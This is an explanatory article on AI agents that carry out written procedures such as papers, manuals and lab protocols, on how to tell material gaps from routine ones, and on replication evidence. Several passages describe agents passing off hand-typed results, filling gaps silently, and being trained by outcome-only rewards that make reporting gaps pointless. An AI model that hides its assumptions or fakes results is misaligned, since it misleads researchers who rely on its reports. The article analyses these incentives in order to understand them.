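# Should an AI flag gaps in a written procedure before executing it?

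## Agents that carry out written procedures

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. Besides replying with text, an agent can open files, run commands, search the web or operate a machine, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. People now often ask agents to carry out a procedure, meaning a written description of how to do something, such as the method section of a scientific paper, a program's manual or a laboratory protocol.

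Procedures are often incomplete because their writers usually had human readers in mind, who could fill in small details from training or ask someone. An agent working from the same text may reach a gap, a point where the work needs a choice that the text does not settle. It can stop and report the gap, or it can pick an answer and carry on. An agent that writes code in seconds can pick an answer so easily that the person who assigned the job may never learn there was a choice to make.

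### The working loop

An agent starts with the procedure's text in its context, the material the model can process at one time. The model drafts a plan and then writes its first action, such as a command to download a dataset. Software outside the model executes the command and adds the output to the context. The model uses that output to write the next action, and the cycle repeats until the model ends the run or time runs out. In OpenAI's *PaperBench* experiments (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), each agent had up to 12 hours and four tools: a command line, a Python interpreter, a web browser and a reader for long documents. At the end of a run, an agent typically hands over its code, its results and a short report on what it did.

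Gaps in a written procedure become a problem when the agent writes code or device commands. A person can read "heat gently" and move on, but a command to a heater must specify a temperature. By the time a command runs, either the agent's decisions or a software library's default values have filled every gap that affects it.

Checking the output afterward catches only some of the resulting errors. A missing file stops the program and produces an error message, which the agent reads and acts on. A wrong but plausible setting produces a number that looks normal, and the agent will notice the error only if it compares that number with something else, which many agents don't do. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 runs in which agents tried to recover published machine-learning results, and found that the most common mistake, which accounted for 63 runs, was writing the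 method without checking any part of it against the published numbers.

### Papers, manuals and laboratory protocols

Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SciReplicate-Bench*, built 100 tasks from 36 papers on language processing. Each task requires turning a few paragraphs and equations that describe an algorithm into working code. The task includes the passage that describes the algorithm, the rest of the paper, the works it cites, and the surrounding code that the new function must fit into. Their system uses two agents. One searches the paper and its references and writes a report that fills in what the passage omits. The other uses this report to write the function, then runs it and corrects the errors. A solution counted as correct only if it gave the reference result on every test case.

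The best model of early 2025 solved 39% of the tasks, though this is little evidence of how current models would perform. Without tools, the models reproduced much of the reference reasoning (an average score of 0.73 out of 1), yet most of them got fewer than one function in ten right. They had the general idea of the algorithm but lacked the details. Some of those details were in the surrounding code, where the second agent could look them up, but Xiang and colleagues also identify missing or inconsistent descriptions in the papers as a main barrier.

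Software documentation gives an agent a fuller text to work from, but gaps still turn up. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, rebuild ten standard Linux utilities, including grep, make and less, with the manuals as the only specification. The agent could not run the existing programs or read their source code. It first turned each manual into a checklist of required behaviours and a set of tests, then wrote a design, and then programmed one checklist item at a time, running the tests as it went.

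In the design stage, the agent lists every gap or ambiguity in the specification and suggests a resolution for each to the human operator. The operator's decisions become part of the plan that the coding agents follow. Other gaps were found only in testing, and the work then went back to an earlier stage. Shafique and colleagues fed the finished programs random input and checked for crashes and hangs. The programs were typically as reliable as the human-written versions and often more so, but the absence of crashes and hangs is only weak evidence of how well the operator resolved the ambiguities.

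*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent that writes instructions for laboratory robots and instruments. It is built on EOS, a program that schedules the equipment in an automated laboratory. One sample request is to add 10 mL of each of three reagents to a flask, mix for 20 seconds with a magnetic mixer and analyse the solution by mass spectrometry. The agent looks up which devices the laboratory has and writes a structured protocol that specifies the device and settings for each task. EOS then checks that the devices exist and that the settings are within permitted ranges, and returns any errors for the agent to fix.

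The sample request gives a mixing time but no mixing speed. A range check accepts any speed within the range, so it cannot determine which one the scientist meant. For such cases the agent has a tool that can ask the scientist up to ten questions, each with suggested answers and a field for a different one. The agent decides when to use it. In 65 trials in a simulated laboratory, the agent produced a correct protocol at the first attempt 97% of the time. In one of the two failures it left out the step of fetching a beaker before mixing colours. Agents have also done real chemistry. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite Coscientist, an earlier system built on the language model GPT-4, which planned and carried out the optimisation of a class of catalytic reactions. A wrong guess at the bench can use up the sample, whereas one in code often only means running the code again.

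### PaperBench and later tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems. Several benchmarks for agents require a reproduction, which means obtaining a published result again with the same data and method. A replication tests the same finding on new data. Usage varies between fields. Starace and colleagues, for instance, use "replicate" to mean rebuilding a paper's experiments from scratch, which is mostly reproduction in the sense used here.

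The benchmark PaperBench consists of 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. The agent receives a paper and must write all the code needed to obtain its results, without looking at the original researchers' code. The graders copy the submission to a fresh machine and run it, so that the agent can't pass off results typed in by hand as the code's output. A second language model then marks the submission against a rubric, a tree of requirements that one of the paper's authors helped to write. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements. Some cover whether the code implements a step correctly, others whether the step ran, and the hardest whether the outcome matches the paper. Each requirement earns 1 or 0, and the score is their weighted average, the sum of *w<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>*, where *s<sub>i</sub>* is what requirement *i* earns, *w<sub>i</sub>* is its weight, and all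 the weights add up to 1.

In the main experiment of early 2025, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. Starace and colleagues also recruited people who had or were pursuing PhDs in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review from September, found no later results for the full version of the test. Developers do report scores on Code-Dev, a cheaper variant in which a model grades the submitted code by reading it and nobody runs it. In August 2026 Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, listed Code-Dev scores of 93.0 for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The nearest figure from 2025 is o1's 43.4%, so the rise is large. However, the 93 should not be compared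 with the 21 on the full version, because o1's scores on the two versions correlated only weakly.

Agents score much lower on newer benchmarks that do run the code. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), published by UniPat AI in October, has 93 tasks from 12 research areas, including antenna design, computational chemistry and robotics. The evaluators delete the agent's outputs, rerun its workflow from scratch and mark only what the rerun produces. They tested ten configurations of leading agents, using models that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The best configuration fully reproduced 13 of the 93 tasks (14%), meaning it scored above 90% on each. No configuration fully reproduced any of 71 tasks. Average scores still reached as high as 59%, so the agents were completing a good part of the work.

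It is hard to say how much of this shortfall comes from gaps in the papers. *PAPERBENCHX* lists unresolved modelling choices as one difficulty, along with operating specialist software and checking results. Salunkhe and colleagues sorted 100 machine learning papers by what the researchers had released. The best agent reproduced the chosen result for 41% of papers with code, data and trained models available. For papers without code, where agents had to work from the text, the best rate was 15%. None of the four models they tested was among the strongest of 2026, so the drop is more informative than the rates. On CORE-Bench, where agents rerun code that the researchers released, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that scores on the hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025, after which the maintainers declared the benchmark solved. Written descriptions seem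 to be a harder starting point than code, though writing code is also more work than running it.

Under this scoring, a lucky guess can earn as much as a good question. Because papers leave things out, Starace and colleagues gave the agents a page of clarifications from the original researchers for each paper, which removed some gaps in advance. For any gaps that remained, the rubric grades the outcome. Suppose a paper omits a setting and the rubric requires 0.001. An agent that happens to pick 0.001 and never mentions the omission earns the point, while one that flags it, tries 0.01 and explains its reasoning does not. The rules of Salunkhe and colleagues go further and explicitly give no credit for reporting a missing artifact. That is reasonable in their setting, since they had checked beforehand what each paper's researchers had released, but it gives an agent no reason to report anything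 missing.

The incentive matters more when this kind of score is used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training shifts the model towards behaviour that scored higher. If the reward counts only matching results, asking a question adds nothing to it and uses up time.

### An invented example: the review classifier

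In an invented paper, researchers train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to label customer reviews as positive, neutral or negative. They write in the method section that they dropped "very short" reviews, trained the classifier for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and measured its F1. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many of the reviews given a label deserve it and how many of the reviews that deserve the label received it. In the appendix, the researchers report 5 epochs instead of 10.

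An agent trying to reproduce the result needs a number to write the first filter, but the paper doesn't define "very short." A cutoff of three words would leave a different dataset than a cutoff of twenty. The paper also gives two contradictory epoch counts, and the program can use only one. It omits the random seed, the number that initializes the random number generator and so determines the classifier's initial state and the order in which it processes the reviews. Two runs with different seeds usually end with slightly different scores.

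The remaining gap is the meaning of "F1". Three categories give three F1 scores, and the paper does not specify how they were combined. Suppose the test set holds 1,000 reviews and the classifier performs as follows.

| Category | Reviews in the category | Reviews given this label | Correct labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 800 | 870 | 780 | 0.93 |
| Neutral | 100 | 50 | 30 | 0.40 |
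| Negative | 100 | 80 | 60 | 0.67 |

Each F1 is twice the number of correct labels, divided by the sum of the two columns before it. Macro F1 is the plain average of the three scores, 0.67. Micro F1 pools all the reviews first, and here it equals the share of reviews labeled correctly, 870 out of 1,000, or 0.87. Both scores come from the same predictions, so if the published score is a micro F1 of 0.87 and the agent computes macro F1, a perfect reproduction will look like a failure.

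At each of these points the agent can do one of three things. First, it can ask which cutoff was used and whether the appendix or the main text is right about the epochs. It need not stop all work to ask. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's description of its September 2026 model, describes the model as filling routine gaps from context and asking when the answer could change the outcome, while it continues with work that does not depend on the reply. If no reply comes, the model proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions.

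The agent can also fill the gaps itself and report its choices. It drops reviews of fewer than five words, trains for 10 epochs, sets the seed to 0, and computes macro F1. It lists these four decisions as assumptions beside the result, where the researcher will see them.

Or the agent can choose the cutoff without mentioning it. The five-word cutoff is then somewhere in several hundred lines of code, and the report shows an F1 of 0.67. A researcher who compares that with the published 0.87 may well conclude that the paper was wrong.

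## What counts as a gap

The invented review paper left four choices open. It's worth asking the researchers how to combine the F1 scores, but probably not which random seed to use. A definition of a gap should explain the difference, because a program of a few hundred lines contains far more than four choices, and the researchers won't want to answer a question about each.

### The readiness test

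*IdeaAmbig* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of incomplete method descriptions, proposes a test for whether a machine-learning method is ready to code. A description passes if a competent implementer can build a faithful first version without unsupported assumptions about the core method. It fails if "two competent implementers could make materially different method-defining choices" and no evidence shows which one the writer intended.

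The word "competent" means the test assumes a reader with the ordinary knowledge of the field, since a beginner would find something missing in every paper. Ma and colleagues don't specify how much knowledge that is. This makes the test difficult to apply to an AI agent, which may know most of a field's papers but have no experience in its laboratories.

The test compares two implementers because one person's confidence is weak evidence that a description is clear. A programmer who reads "F1" and computes the macro average may never suspect that a colleague would just as readily compute the micro average. A description fails the test if two implementers could differ in this way. An agent can therefore apply the test alone by looking for a second reading that a sensible person could defend.

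"Method-defining" limits the test to choices that belong to the method itself, such as the algorithm, data preparation or scoring method. Ma and colleagues exclude problems with software installation, hardware and running time. This distinction is fairly easy to make in machine learning. It is harder in laboratory work because a crucial step may depend on equipment or a reagent that is neither described in the literature nor sold commercially, as Weller (2021) points out in *The Protocol Gap*.

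Evidence about what a vague term means can come from anywhere the reader can look. Suppose the review paper also reported accuracy, and accuracy equalled F1 in every row of its results. A reader could then work out that the researchers had used micro F1, which equals accuracy here, even though the word "F1" is vague on its own.

The word "intended" makes the writer's meaning the standard. Dropping reviews of fewer than eight words might produce a better classifier than the published one, but it would be a different experiment. This standard suits reproduction, but it fits less well when a laboratory wants a working instrument and doesn't much care what the original builders intended.

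### Missing, ambiguous and contradictory text

Ma and colleagues sort the failures into three types. Information is missing when the text omits a needed choice, as when a paper condenses a graph into a single vector but doesn't specify whether to take the mean, the sum or the maximum. Information is ambiguous when the text mentions the choice but can be read in several ways. In one of their examples, a reviewer couldn't tell whether an experiment retrained a whole network or only a new classifier on top of it, and the author had to explain that the network stayed fixed. Information is contradictory when two places describe the choice in incompatible ways. One paper on graph networks described three layers feeding straight into a classifier, but the released code first joined the outputs of all three.

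The four choices in the review classifier sort as follows.

| Choice | What the paper contains | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Nothing | Missing |
| Cutoff for "very short" | A phrase without a number | Ambiguous |
| Way of combining F1 scores | A name that fits several calculations | Ambiguous |
| Number of epochs | 10 in the method section, 5 in the appendix | Contradictory |

The boundaries between types of gap are not sharp. Under Ma and colleagues' codebook, the F1 would probably count as a missing evaluation detail, since the paper omits the rule for combining scores. While they were developing the scheme, two annotators working separately agreed on the type in 84% of cases. Knowing the type mostly helps in wording a report, because a contradiction comes with candidate answers, while a missing value may have no obvious ones. The type doesn't indicate how important a gap is, since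 a missing seed and a missing training objective are the same type.

### What resembles a gap

Some omissions are routine details. Ma and colleagues don't count a missing batch size (the number of examples a model processes between updates) as a gap, and they treat ordinary learning rates, epoch counts and seeds the same way. But a small omission can look routine when it isn't. GPT-5.6 Sol judged one of their descriptions complete even though it left out a step called LeakyReLU. The description was of a graph attention network, which scores each neighbour of a point in a graph and then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. LeakyReLU multiplies negative scores by 0.2 before the conversion. For two neighbours with scores of 1 and −1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12 without the step, and 0.77 and 0.23 with it.

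A writer may also leave a choice open on purpose. If a procedure says "Use any standard optimizer," any standard optimizer is faithful to it, so the implementer has no reason to stop and ask, though later readers may still want to know which one they used. Leaving a choice unmentioned doesn't show that the writer would have accepted any option, and Ma and colleagues exempt only choices that the text explicitly leaves open.

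Conventions are harder to separate from gaps. If everyone in a field prepares images the same way, readers in that field will know what to do even if a paper doesn't describe the preparation, but an outsider will see a gap. Reviewing Harry Collins's 2010 book on unspoken knowledge, Taber summarises the idea that much of this knowledge belongs to a community and individuals draw on it. But a laboratory can mistake its own habits for the field's. Weller describes groups that leave out a method because they consider it standard, although the details vary between laboratories. For instance, "phosphate buffer" doesn't specify the solution's acidity or concentration.

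An error differs from a gap because the text does settle the choice, but settles it wrongly. If a paper calls for 1,000 epochs where the researchers used 100, an agent that trains for 1,000 is following the text and has made no assumption. An agent should report a suspected error too, but it is then proposing to depart from the text, which is a bigger step than adding to it. Sometimes an error creates a gap. In a paper on fair decision-making, the written objective multiplied each term by its own weight, while the released code multiplied every term by every weight. One of the two had to be wrong, and a reader with only the paper and the code could not be sure which.

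Finally, the detail may be in the text but far from where the reader needs it. Ma and colleagues reject a reviewer's question about the number of attention heads in a model because the answer was in an appendix. An agent has to search before it can call something a gap. The search can also fail. Weller describes references for a method that lead only to a paper on a similar topic, or to another reference that doesn't lead to the method.

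### Materiality

A gap is material when reasonable ways of filling it lead to different results or to a different method. For numerical results the definition takes a simple form. Let *F* be the set of reasonable fillings, and let *y*(*f*) be the result that filling *f* produces. The spread of outcomes is

*S* = max *y*(*f*) − min *y*(*f*), over every *f* in *F*.

The gap is material if *S* is larger than *d*, the smallest difference that would change what someone concludes or does.

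For the F1 in the review example, *F* has at least three members: macro F1, micro F1, and weighted F1, which weights each category by its number of reviews. Weighted F1 is 0.85 here, and the results range from 0.67 to 0.87, so *S* is 0.20. Suppose changing the seed moves the score by at most 0.01. If the paper claims a lead of 0.05 over a rival classifier, the choice of F1 is material and the seed isn't. If the claimed lead were 0.005, the seed would be material as well.

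*F* should contain only reasonable choices, meaning those that a competent person could defend from the text. If it includes choices like a 500-word cutoff for "very short", almost any gap will look material. An agent also has to estimate *S* at the start, because measuring it would mean running every version.

A gap can matter even when different ways of filling it lead to equal scores. In one paper that Ma and colleagues used, several learning agents took turns to update, but the text didn't explain how their order was chosen. The original researchers had drawn one random order and kept it throughout. Drawing a new order each round might produce a similar score, but the agents would have to communicate differently, and anyone building on the method would need to know that.

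Because *F* and *d* depend on the task, the same omission can be trivial in one procedure and material in another. For example, a learning rate sets how large a step a model takes at each update. In a paper that introduces a dataset, the tested models may rank in the same order at any customary rate. In a paper claiming that one training algorithm beats another, the rate chosen for each can determine which performs better. Ma and colleagues partly allow for this by not counting a missing value as a gap, though they do count a missing explanation of how the researchers chose a setting that the results depend on.

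Laboratory protocols have gaps too. Giraldo, Garcia and Corcho (2018), in *A guideline for reporting experimental protocols in life sciences*, analysed 530 protocols and quote an instruction to store samples "at room temperature" until digestion. They ask how many degrees that is, and for how long. They don't measure how much the answer matters, but a common rule of thumb is that reactions double in speed with every 10 °C. A reaction at 25 °C would then run about 1.6 times as fast as one at 18 °C, and both are plausible room temperatures. The difference disappears if the chemist waits for the reaction to finish, but if the protocol calls for stopping it after ten minutes and measuring the product, room temperature could change the result more than the effect under study does.

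### Why no procedure is complete

According to an old argument, even a perfect writer could not close every gap. Part of the argument is a regress, in which each new rule brings terms that need interpreting in turn. Suppose the review paper had included an instruction to drop reviews of fewer than five words. A reader would then have to decide what counts as a word. If the writer added that a word is anything between two spaces, the reader would still have to decide whether a lone emoji counts.

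Lewis Carroll made this point about logic in an 1895 dialogue. A tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses the conclusion until Achilles writes down the rule that the premises imply it. Achilles adds the rule as a further premise. The tortoise then asks for another rule, that the longer list of premises implies the conclusion, and so on without end.

People do manage to follow rules. Ludwig Wittgenstein opened *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with a shopkeeper who receives a slip marked "five red apples" and acts on it. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (2014) quotes his line "Explanations come to an end somewhere." Later in the book, Wittgenstein compares a rule to a signpost, which is in order if it serves its purpose in normal circumstances. A procedure can meet that standard, which is more modest than completeness.

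Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, had a different reason for thinking instructions incomplete. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell," and gave the example of a cyclist who has this tacit knowledge, keeping their balance with no idea how. A teacher can give instructions, but to the extent that they work only through the pupil's own intelligent effort, they don't define what the pupil must do. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), in a passage quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020), Polanyi describes the rules of an art as maxims, useful only to someone who can fit them into a practical grasp of the art. He conceded that close attention can bring some tacit knowledge into words, as when motion studies identify the movements in a skill. His argument therefore shows that something will always remain unwritten, but not that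 any particular detail must.

The best-known evidence comes from physics. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that copied the laser did so through visits, phone calls or staff who moved between laboratories. One team had an unusually detailed article, with scale drawings and part numbers, and still began by phoning its authors to check the tolerances.

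It is less clear how much of this was tacit knowledge. Laboratories competed, and some told visitors only what they asked about. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article never contains enough for others to repeat the work. Some builders thought the early articles more misleading than helpful, although Collins, in Physics Today's *Q&A*, recalled the information in the journals as very good. Better papers might have helped, but they would not have been enough, since even the laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand the lasers.

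Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a study of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system, explains why such omissions are hard to notice. Instructions describe objects and actions in general terms, and the person following them has to match the description to the tray or lever in front of them. When this goes well, neither the writer nor the follower thinks much about it. Afterwards the instructions serve as the account of what happened, which leaves out everything else the follower did. Longer instructions only partly solve this. Suchman cites research in which people explained how to assemble a toy water pump. Those who couldn't interact with the learner tended to describe too much, trying to anticipate every difficulty, while those in the same room began with very little and watched for trouble.

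### What an agent could still report

A point that needs interpretation counts as a gap only if its sensible readings would lead to materially different results. Most such points have only one sensible reading, or several that lead to the same result. For example, if only three reviews in 50,000 consist of an emoji, whether an emoji counts as a word can't meaningfully change the F1 score. If every point that needs interpretation counted, an agent couldn't report them all, and the list would be useless long before it ended. The readiness test also assumes a competent reader, so a procedure can leave a good deal of tacit knowledge unstated.

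There is some evidence that people can tell which gaps are material. In *IdeaAmbig*, two annotators working independently agreed in 92% of the real-world cases on whether a description was ready. However, those cases came from gaps that somebody had already run into and resolved, so agreement on a new text may well be lower.

The laser builders misjudged which details were material, in both directions. The success of one laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property that builders at the time thought insignificant. The shape of the electrodes seemed to need very precise machining, which one laboratory found impossible. But another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that sharing this news would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. An agent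 could plausibly report most of the gaps that look material to an informed reader, but some of its reports would be wrong.

### Gaps that expertise hides

An expert may fill a gap so easily that they don't notice making a choice. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. Physicists in Moscow had reported very slow decay for about 20 years, and until 1999 no one elsewhere could match their result. Experimenters hang the crystal from a thread in a vacuum, set it vibrating and time the decay. Any energy that leaks into the thread spoils the reading.

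A team in Glasgow was testing sapphire for use in gravitational wave detectors, and used threads about as long as those planned for the detectors. A Moscow physicist who came to work with them used the shortest thread he could, which made the thread less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal. The Moscow group's book had a diagram with a very short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a simplified sketch. One likely cause of this gap is what Collins calls mismatched salience, where the two sides pay attention to different variables, so one side doesn't think to mention a variable and the other doesn't think to ask about it.

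This was a gap under the readiness test because two competent teams chose differently. If every team had used a short thread, it would have been a convention. An expert filling in the detail can't feel whether it is a gap or a convention, and an agent that fills in a default value may be no better at telling them apart. To find such a gap, the reader has to consider how someone else would fill it.

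### Gaps that appear only after failure

Other gaps go unnoticed because nobody yet knows that the choice matters. The Moscow book said that a fatty film between thread and crystal was important, and suggested pork fat. Exact amounts were hard to put into words. The visiting physicist sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear instead, and the Glasgow team started doing the same. They then found by trial and error that some people's skin grease worked reliably, some people's worked now and then, and some people's skin was too dry, differences that no reader of the book could have known to ask about beforehand.

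A failed run suggests that something is missing from the instructions but doesn't show what. Every detail they didn't mention then looks like a possible cause, including those that made no difference. Suchman describes a study of a school science lesson in which children took turns at an exercise with two equivalent pans of water. After one child failed with the first pan and another succeeded with the second, the whole class soon began avoiding the "unlucky" one.

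Failure is also hard to interpret when nobody has said how often to expect it. Collins proposed that experimenters publish how difficult their work was, and drafted a sample statement. In it, the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and each new sample after that took around seven runs. A team that knew those figures would have little reason yet to suspect a missing detail if its first five runs failed.

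## What published methods leave out, and what it changes

The laser and the sapphire crystal were unusually hard to copy, so they are weak evidence about ordinary papers. To learn how often published methods omit something readers need, someone has to try to work from each paper in a set and write down what is missing.

### Designing 193 cancer experiments

From 2013 to 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat key experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes the obstacles. The team chose 193 experiments and tried to write a complete protocol for each from the paper and its supplementary files. It could not do this for any of them without questions for the original researchers, and it rated how much clarification each experiment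 needed.

| Clarification needed | Experiments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Few | 17 | 9% |
| Some | 77 | 40% |
| Moderate | 60 | 31% |
| Strong | 29 | 15% |
| Extreme | 10 | 5% |

The zero in the first row reflects a strict standard. The published methods for one experiment in the "few" group left out reagent catalogue numbers, the cell density at one step and some instrument settings. A laboratory that knew the technique could probably have chosen sensible values. The methods for one in the "extreme" group left out the number of cells to inject into each mouse, how to inject them, the exact days for taking measurements and the calculation behind the reported ratios. Errington and colleagues didn't sort the omissions by whether they would have changed the result. The 99 experiments that needed moderate clarification or more, about half of the total, are probably a better guide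 to how often the gaps matter than the full 193.

The team sent the original researchers its draft protocols and questions. The researchers were very or extremely helpful for 79 experiments (41%). For 61 (32%) they were no help at all or never replied, and for the other 53 they were somewhere in between. When asked for specific steps, one replied that "a standard procedure was used", which is the habit Weller complained of. Researchers who were sent long lists of questions were only slightly less helpful than those sent short ones (the correlation was −0.20), so the workload explains little of the lack of help.

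Good answers from a paper's authors could resolve a lot of uncertainty about its methods. A paper on the protein caveolin-1 described its mice in a way that fit several strains, and its authors supplied the stock numbers of the right ones. They also sent the criteria their ethics committee had approved for euthanizing sick mice, which had determined how many days the original experiment ran.

When the team got no answer, it filled the gaps itself. One paper tested a cancer drug together with a peptide that helps it enter tumours, but gave no detailed protocol for growing the prostate tumours in mice. The replicating laboratory used its own standard approach. It also had to work out how the original researchers had decided which parts of a stained slide counted as positive. The team stated these assumptions in a Registered Report, a plan that a journal's reviewers assess before the experiment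 starts. The journal always invited the original authors, who were best placed to object to the assumptions, to take part in the review.

The papers' results sections had gaps too, and these affected the new protocols. To use enough animals or samples for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, the team had to know how large the original effect was. Public data existed for four of the 193 experiments, and the team got no data for 131 (68%) even after asking. It often had to measure the heights of bars and error bars in published graphs. Where a paper showed only a representative image, the team treated that single data point as the average and tried a range of guesses for the variation around it.

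### Protocols that still needed changes

Before starting laboratory work, the team put its questions to the authors and then sent the protocols through peer review. It started 76 of the 87 experiments with reviewed protocols. Only 25 ran as written, and the other 51 (67%) needed changes, from a different antibody concentration to a new source of tumour cells. The team could make all the necessary changes in 21 of those 51 (41%), some in 18, and none in 12. It eventually completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, at about $53,000 per experiment.

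One of the completed experiments tested a drug on mice with tumour cells engineered to glow. The protocol was to inject the cells, wait for the light to reach a set brightness and then start the drug. In the first attempt the disease progressed, but the team detected no light, so treatment never began. The team then selected the brightest cells, ran a pilot study to find better timing, and finished the experiment. Another protocol required at least 80% of the cells to express an added gene. The team gave up after several attempts, some with changes the original authors had suggested, and the original claim remains untested.

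Errington and colleagues list several possible explanations for the 67%, so it shouldn't be read as a rate of missing detail. The original researchers may have left out a step, the effect may depend on a factor no one has identified, the replicating laboratory may have departed from the protocol without noticing, or the original finding may be wrong. In most cases the project team couldn't tell these apart.

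Reviewers also changed their minds about which details mattered. A team replicating a study of Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, couldn't get all the original cell lines and proposed others from the same disease. The reviewers of the plan raised no concern. When the results didn't match the original, reviewers pointed to the substituted cells as a likely cause and wanted the team to call the replication inconclusive. The team refused because nobody had tested that explanation. The substitution may have mattered, but reviewers' judgements about which details matter are more credible when they make them before seeing the result.

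### Machine-learning papers and their code

Papers can leave out much of a computational method, even though the computer needs every step in writing. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared 8,921 requirements from PaperBench's rubrics, covering 23 papers, with the text of those papers. The papers fully specified 45.4% of the requirements overall and 37.3% of those about writing the code. The largest group of gaps, 26.2% of the total, was missing hyperparameters, the settings such as a learning rate that researchers choose before training starts.

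The rubrics are very detailed, so many of these gaps are probably routine settings of the kind that Ma and colleagues don't count. The comparison also covered only the papers, and a reader who has the researchers' code can find many of the missing values there. A low score for papers also supports Liu and colleagues' own proposal, which is to replace the paper with a package of files for AI agents containing the reasoning, code, raw results and a record of failed attempts. How much detail counts as "fully specified" is a matter of judgement.

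Their test of the new format gives a rough idea of the benefit of better documentation. Agents that worked from the packages answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, compared with 72.4% for agents with the paper and its code. The success rate at reproduction rose from 57.4% to 64.4%. The packages removed about three quarters of the wrong answers but only about a sixth of the failed reproductions. Agents evidently also fail for reasons other than missing details, though missing details may still cause some of the remaining failures, because the program that converts old papers into packages can't restore what no one wrote down.

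Papers also leave out what didn't work. Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and found that failed runs accounted for 90% of the money spent. An agent with no record of earlier failures may spend money repeating them. When Liu and colleagues gave agents such records, the agents made faster progress on open-ended tasks, though the records could also keep a capable agent from trying anything very different.

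A detail missing from a paper can matter more than the paper's main idea. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, is best known for a formula that limits how far a single update can change the model's behaviour. Its code also contained refinements, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during training, that researchers had treated as side details or left undescribed outside the code. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) tested PPO and an older algorithm, TRPO, with and without these refinements, and found that they accounted for most of PPO's advantage. Someone who rebuilt PPO from its central formula alone would have a working program and could reasonably conclude that the published gains were exaggerated.

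Two years later, Shengyi Huang, Rousslan Dossa and colleagues catalogued such details in *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*. Many apply only to certain tasks, such as video games or robot control, so a programmer also has to know which ones to use.

### Studies that use language models

A study that uses a language model has to specify the model version, the exact prompt, and what the program does with the reply. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 articles from two 2024 software-engineering conferences. The table shows how many reported each item.

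| Item | Articles out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Which model the researchers used | 77 |
| The prompts, or templates for them | 50 |
| Temperature, which controls how random the output is | 29 |
| How the study handled the limit on input length | 22 |
| Other sampling settings (top-p and top-k) | 14 |

Angermeir and colleagues then tried to repeat the results of the 69 articles that used OpenAI's models. Of these, 18 seemed at first to come with complete code and data, but only five were complete enough to run. None of the five reproduced fully and two reproduced in part, but five is a very small sample. Many of the other articles could not be tested, since 35 of the 85 provided no code or data and another 15 provided too little to recover what was missing.

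In one of the three failures, the original researchers had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other programming languages. Fifteen reruns gave roughly 46% to 55%. The article didn't specify which version of GPT-4 was used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick one. In another failure, the original researchers had added information to prompts that asked a model to summarise code. Angermeir's team had to guess both the model version and how to switch the method on. In their reruns, the method still did slightly better than the ordinary prompt for Java but worse for Python and PHP, so a reader who relied on them would reach a different conclusion about whether the method works. It's unclear how much of the change came from the missing information, because OpenAI had also withdrawn some of the models and may have changed others.

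Similar problems arise in social science simulations that use language models to play groups of people. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, reviewed 28 published simulations of this kind to see whether a programmer with only the paper and its linked files could determine each detail or would have to guess. On average, each paper left about 25 choices open. No paper fully specified how its program builds the main prompt and turns the model's reply into an action.

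Across the items on building prompts and handling replies, 236 of 306 scores (77%) were below "determined", including scores for items that a paper settled in part. One person did the scoring, so Downes and colleagues call the figure indicative. The most neglected items concerned replies the program can't use, such as a paragraph where it expected a single letter. Of the 27 papers to which the question applied, 23 contained nothing about whether the program asks again.

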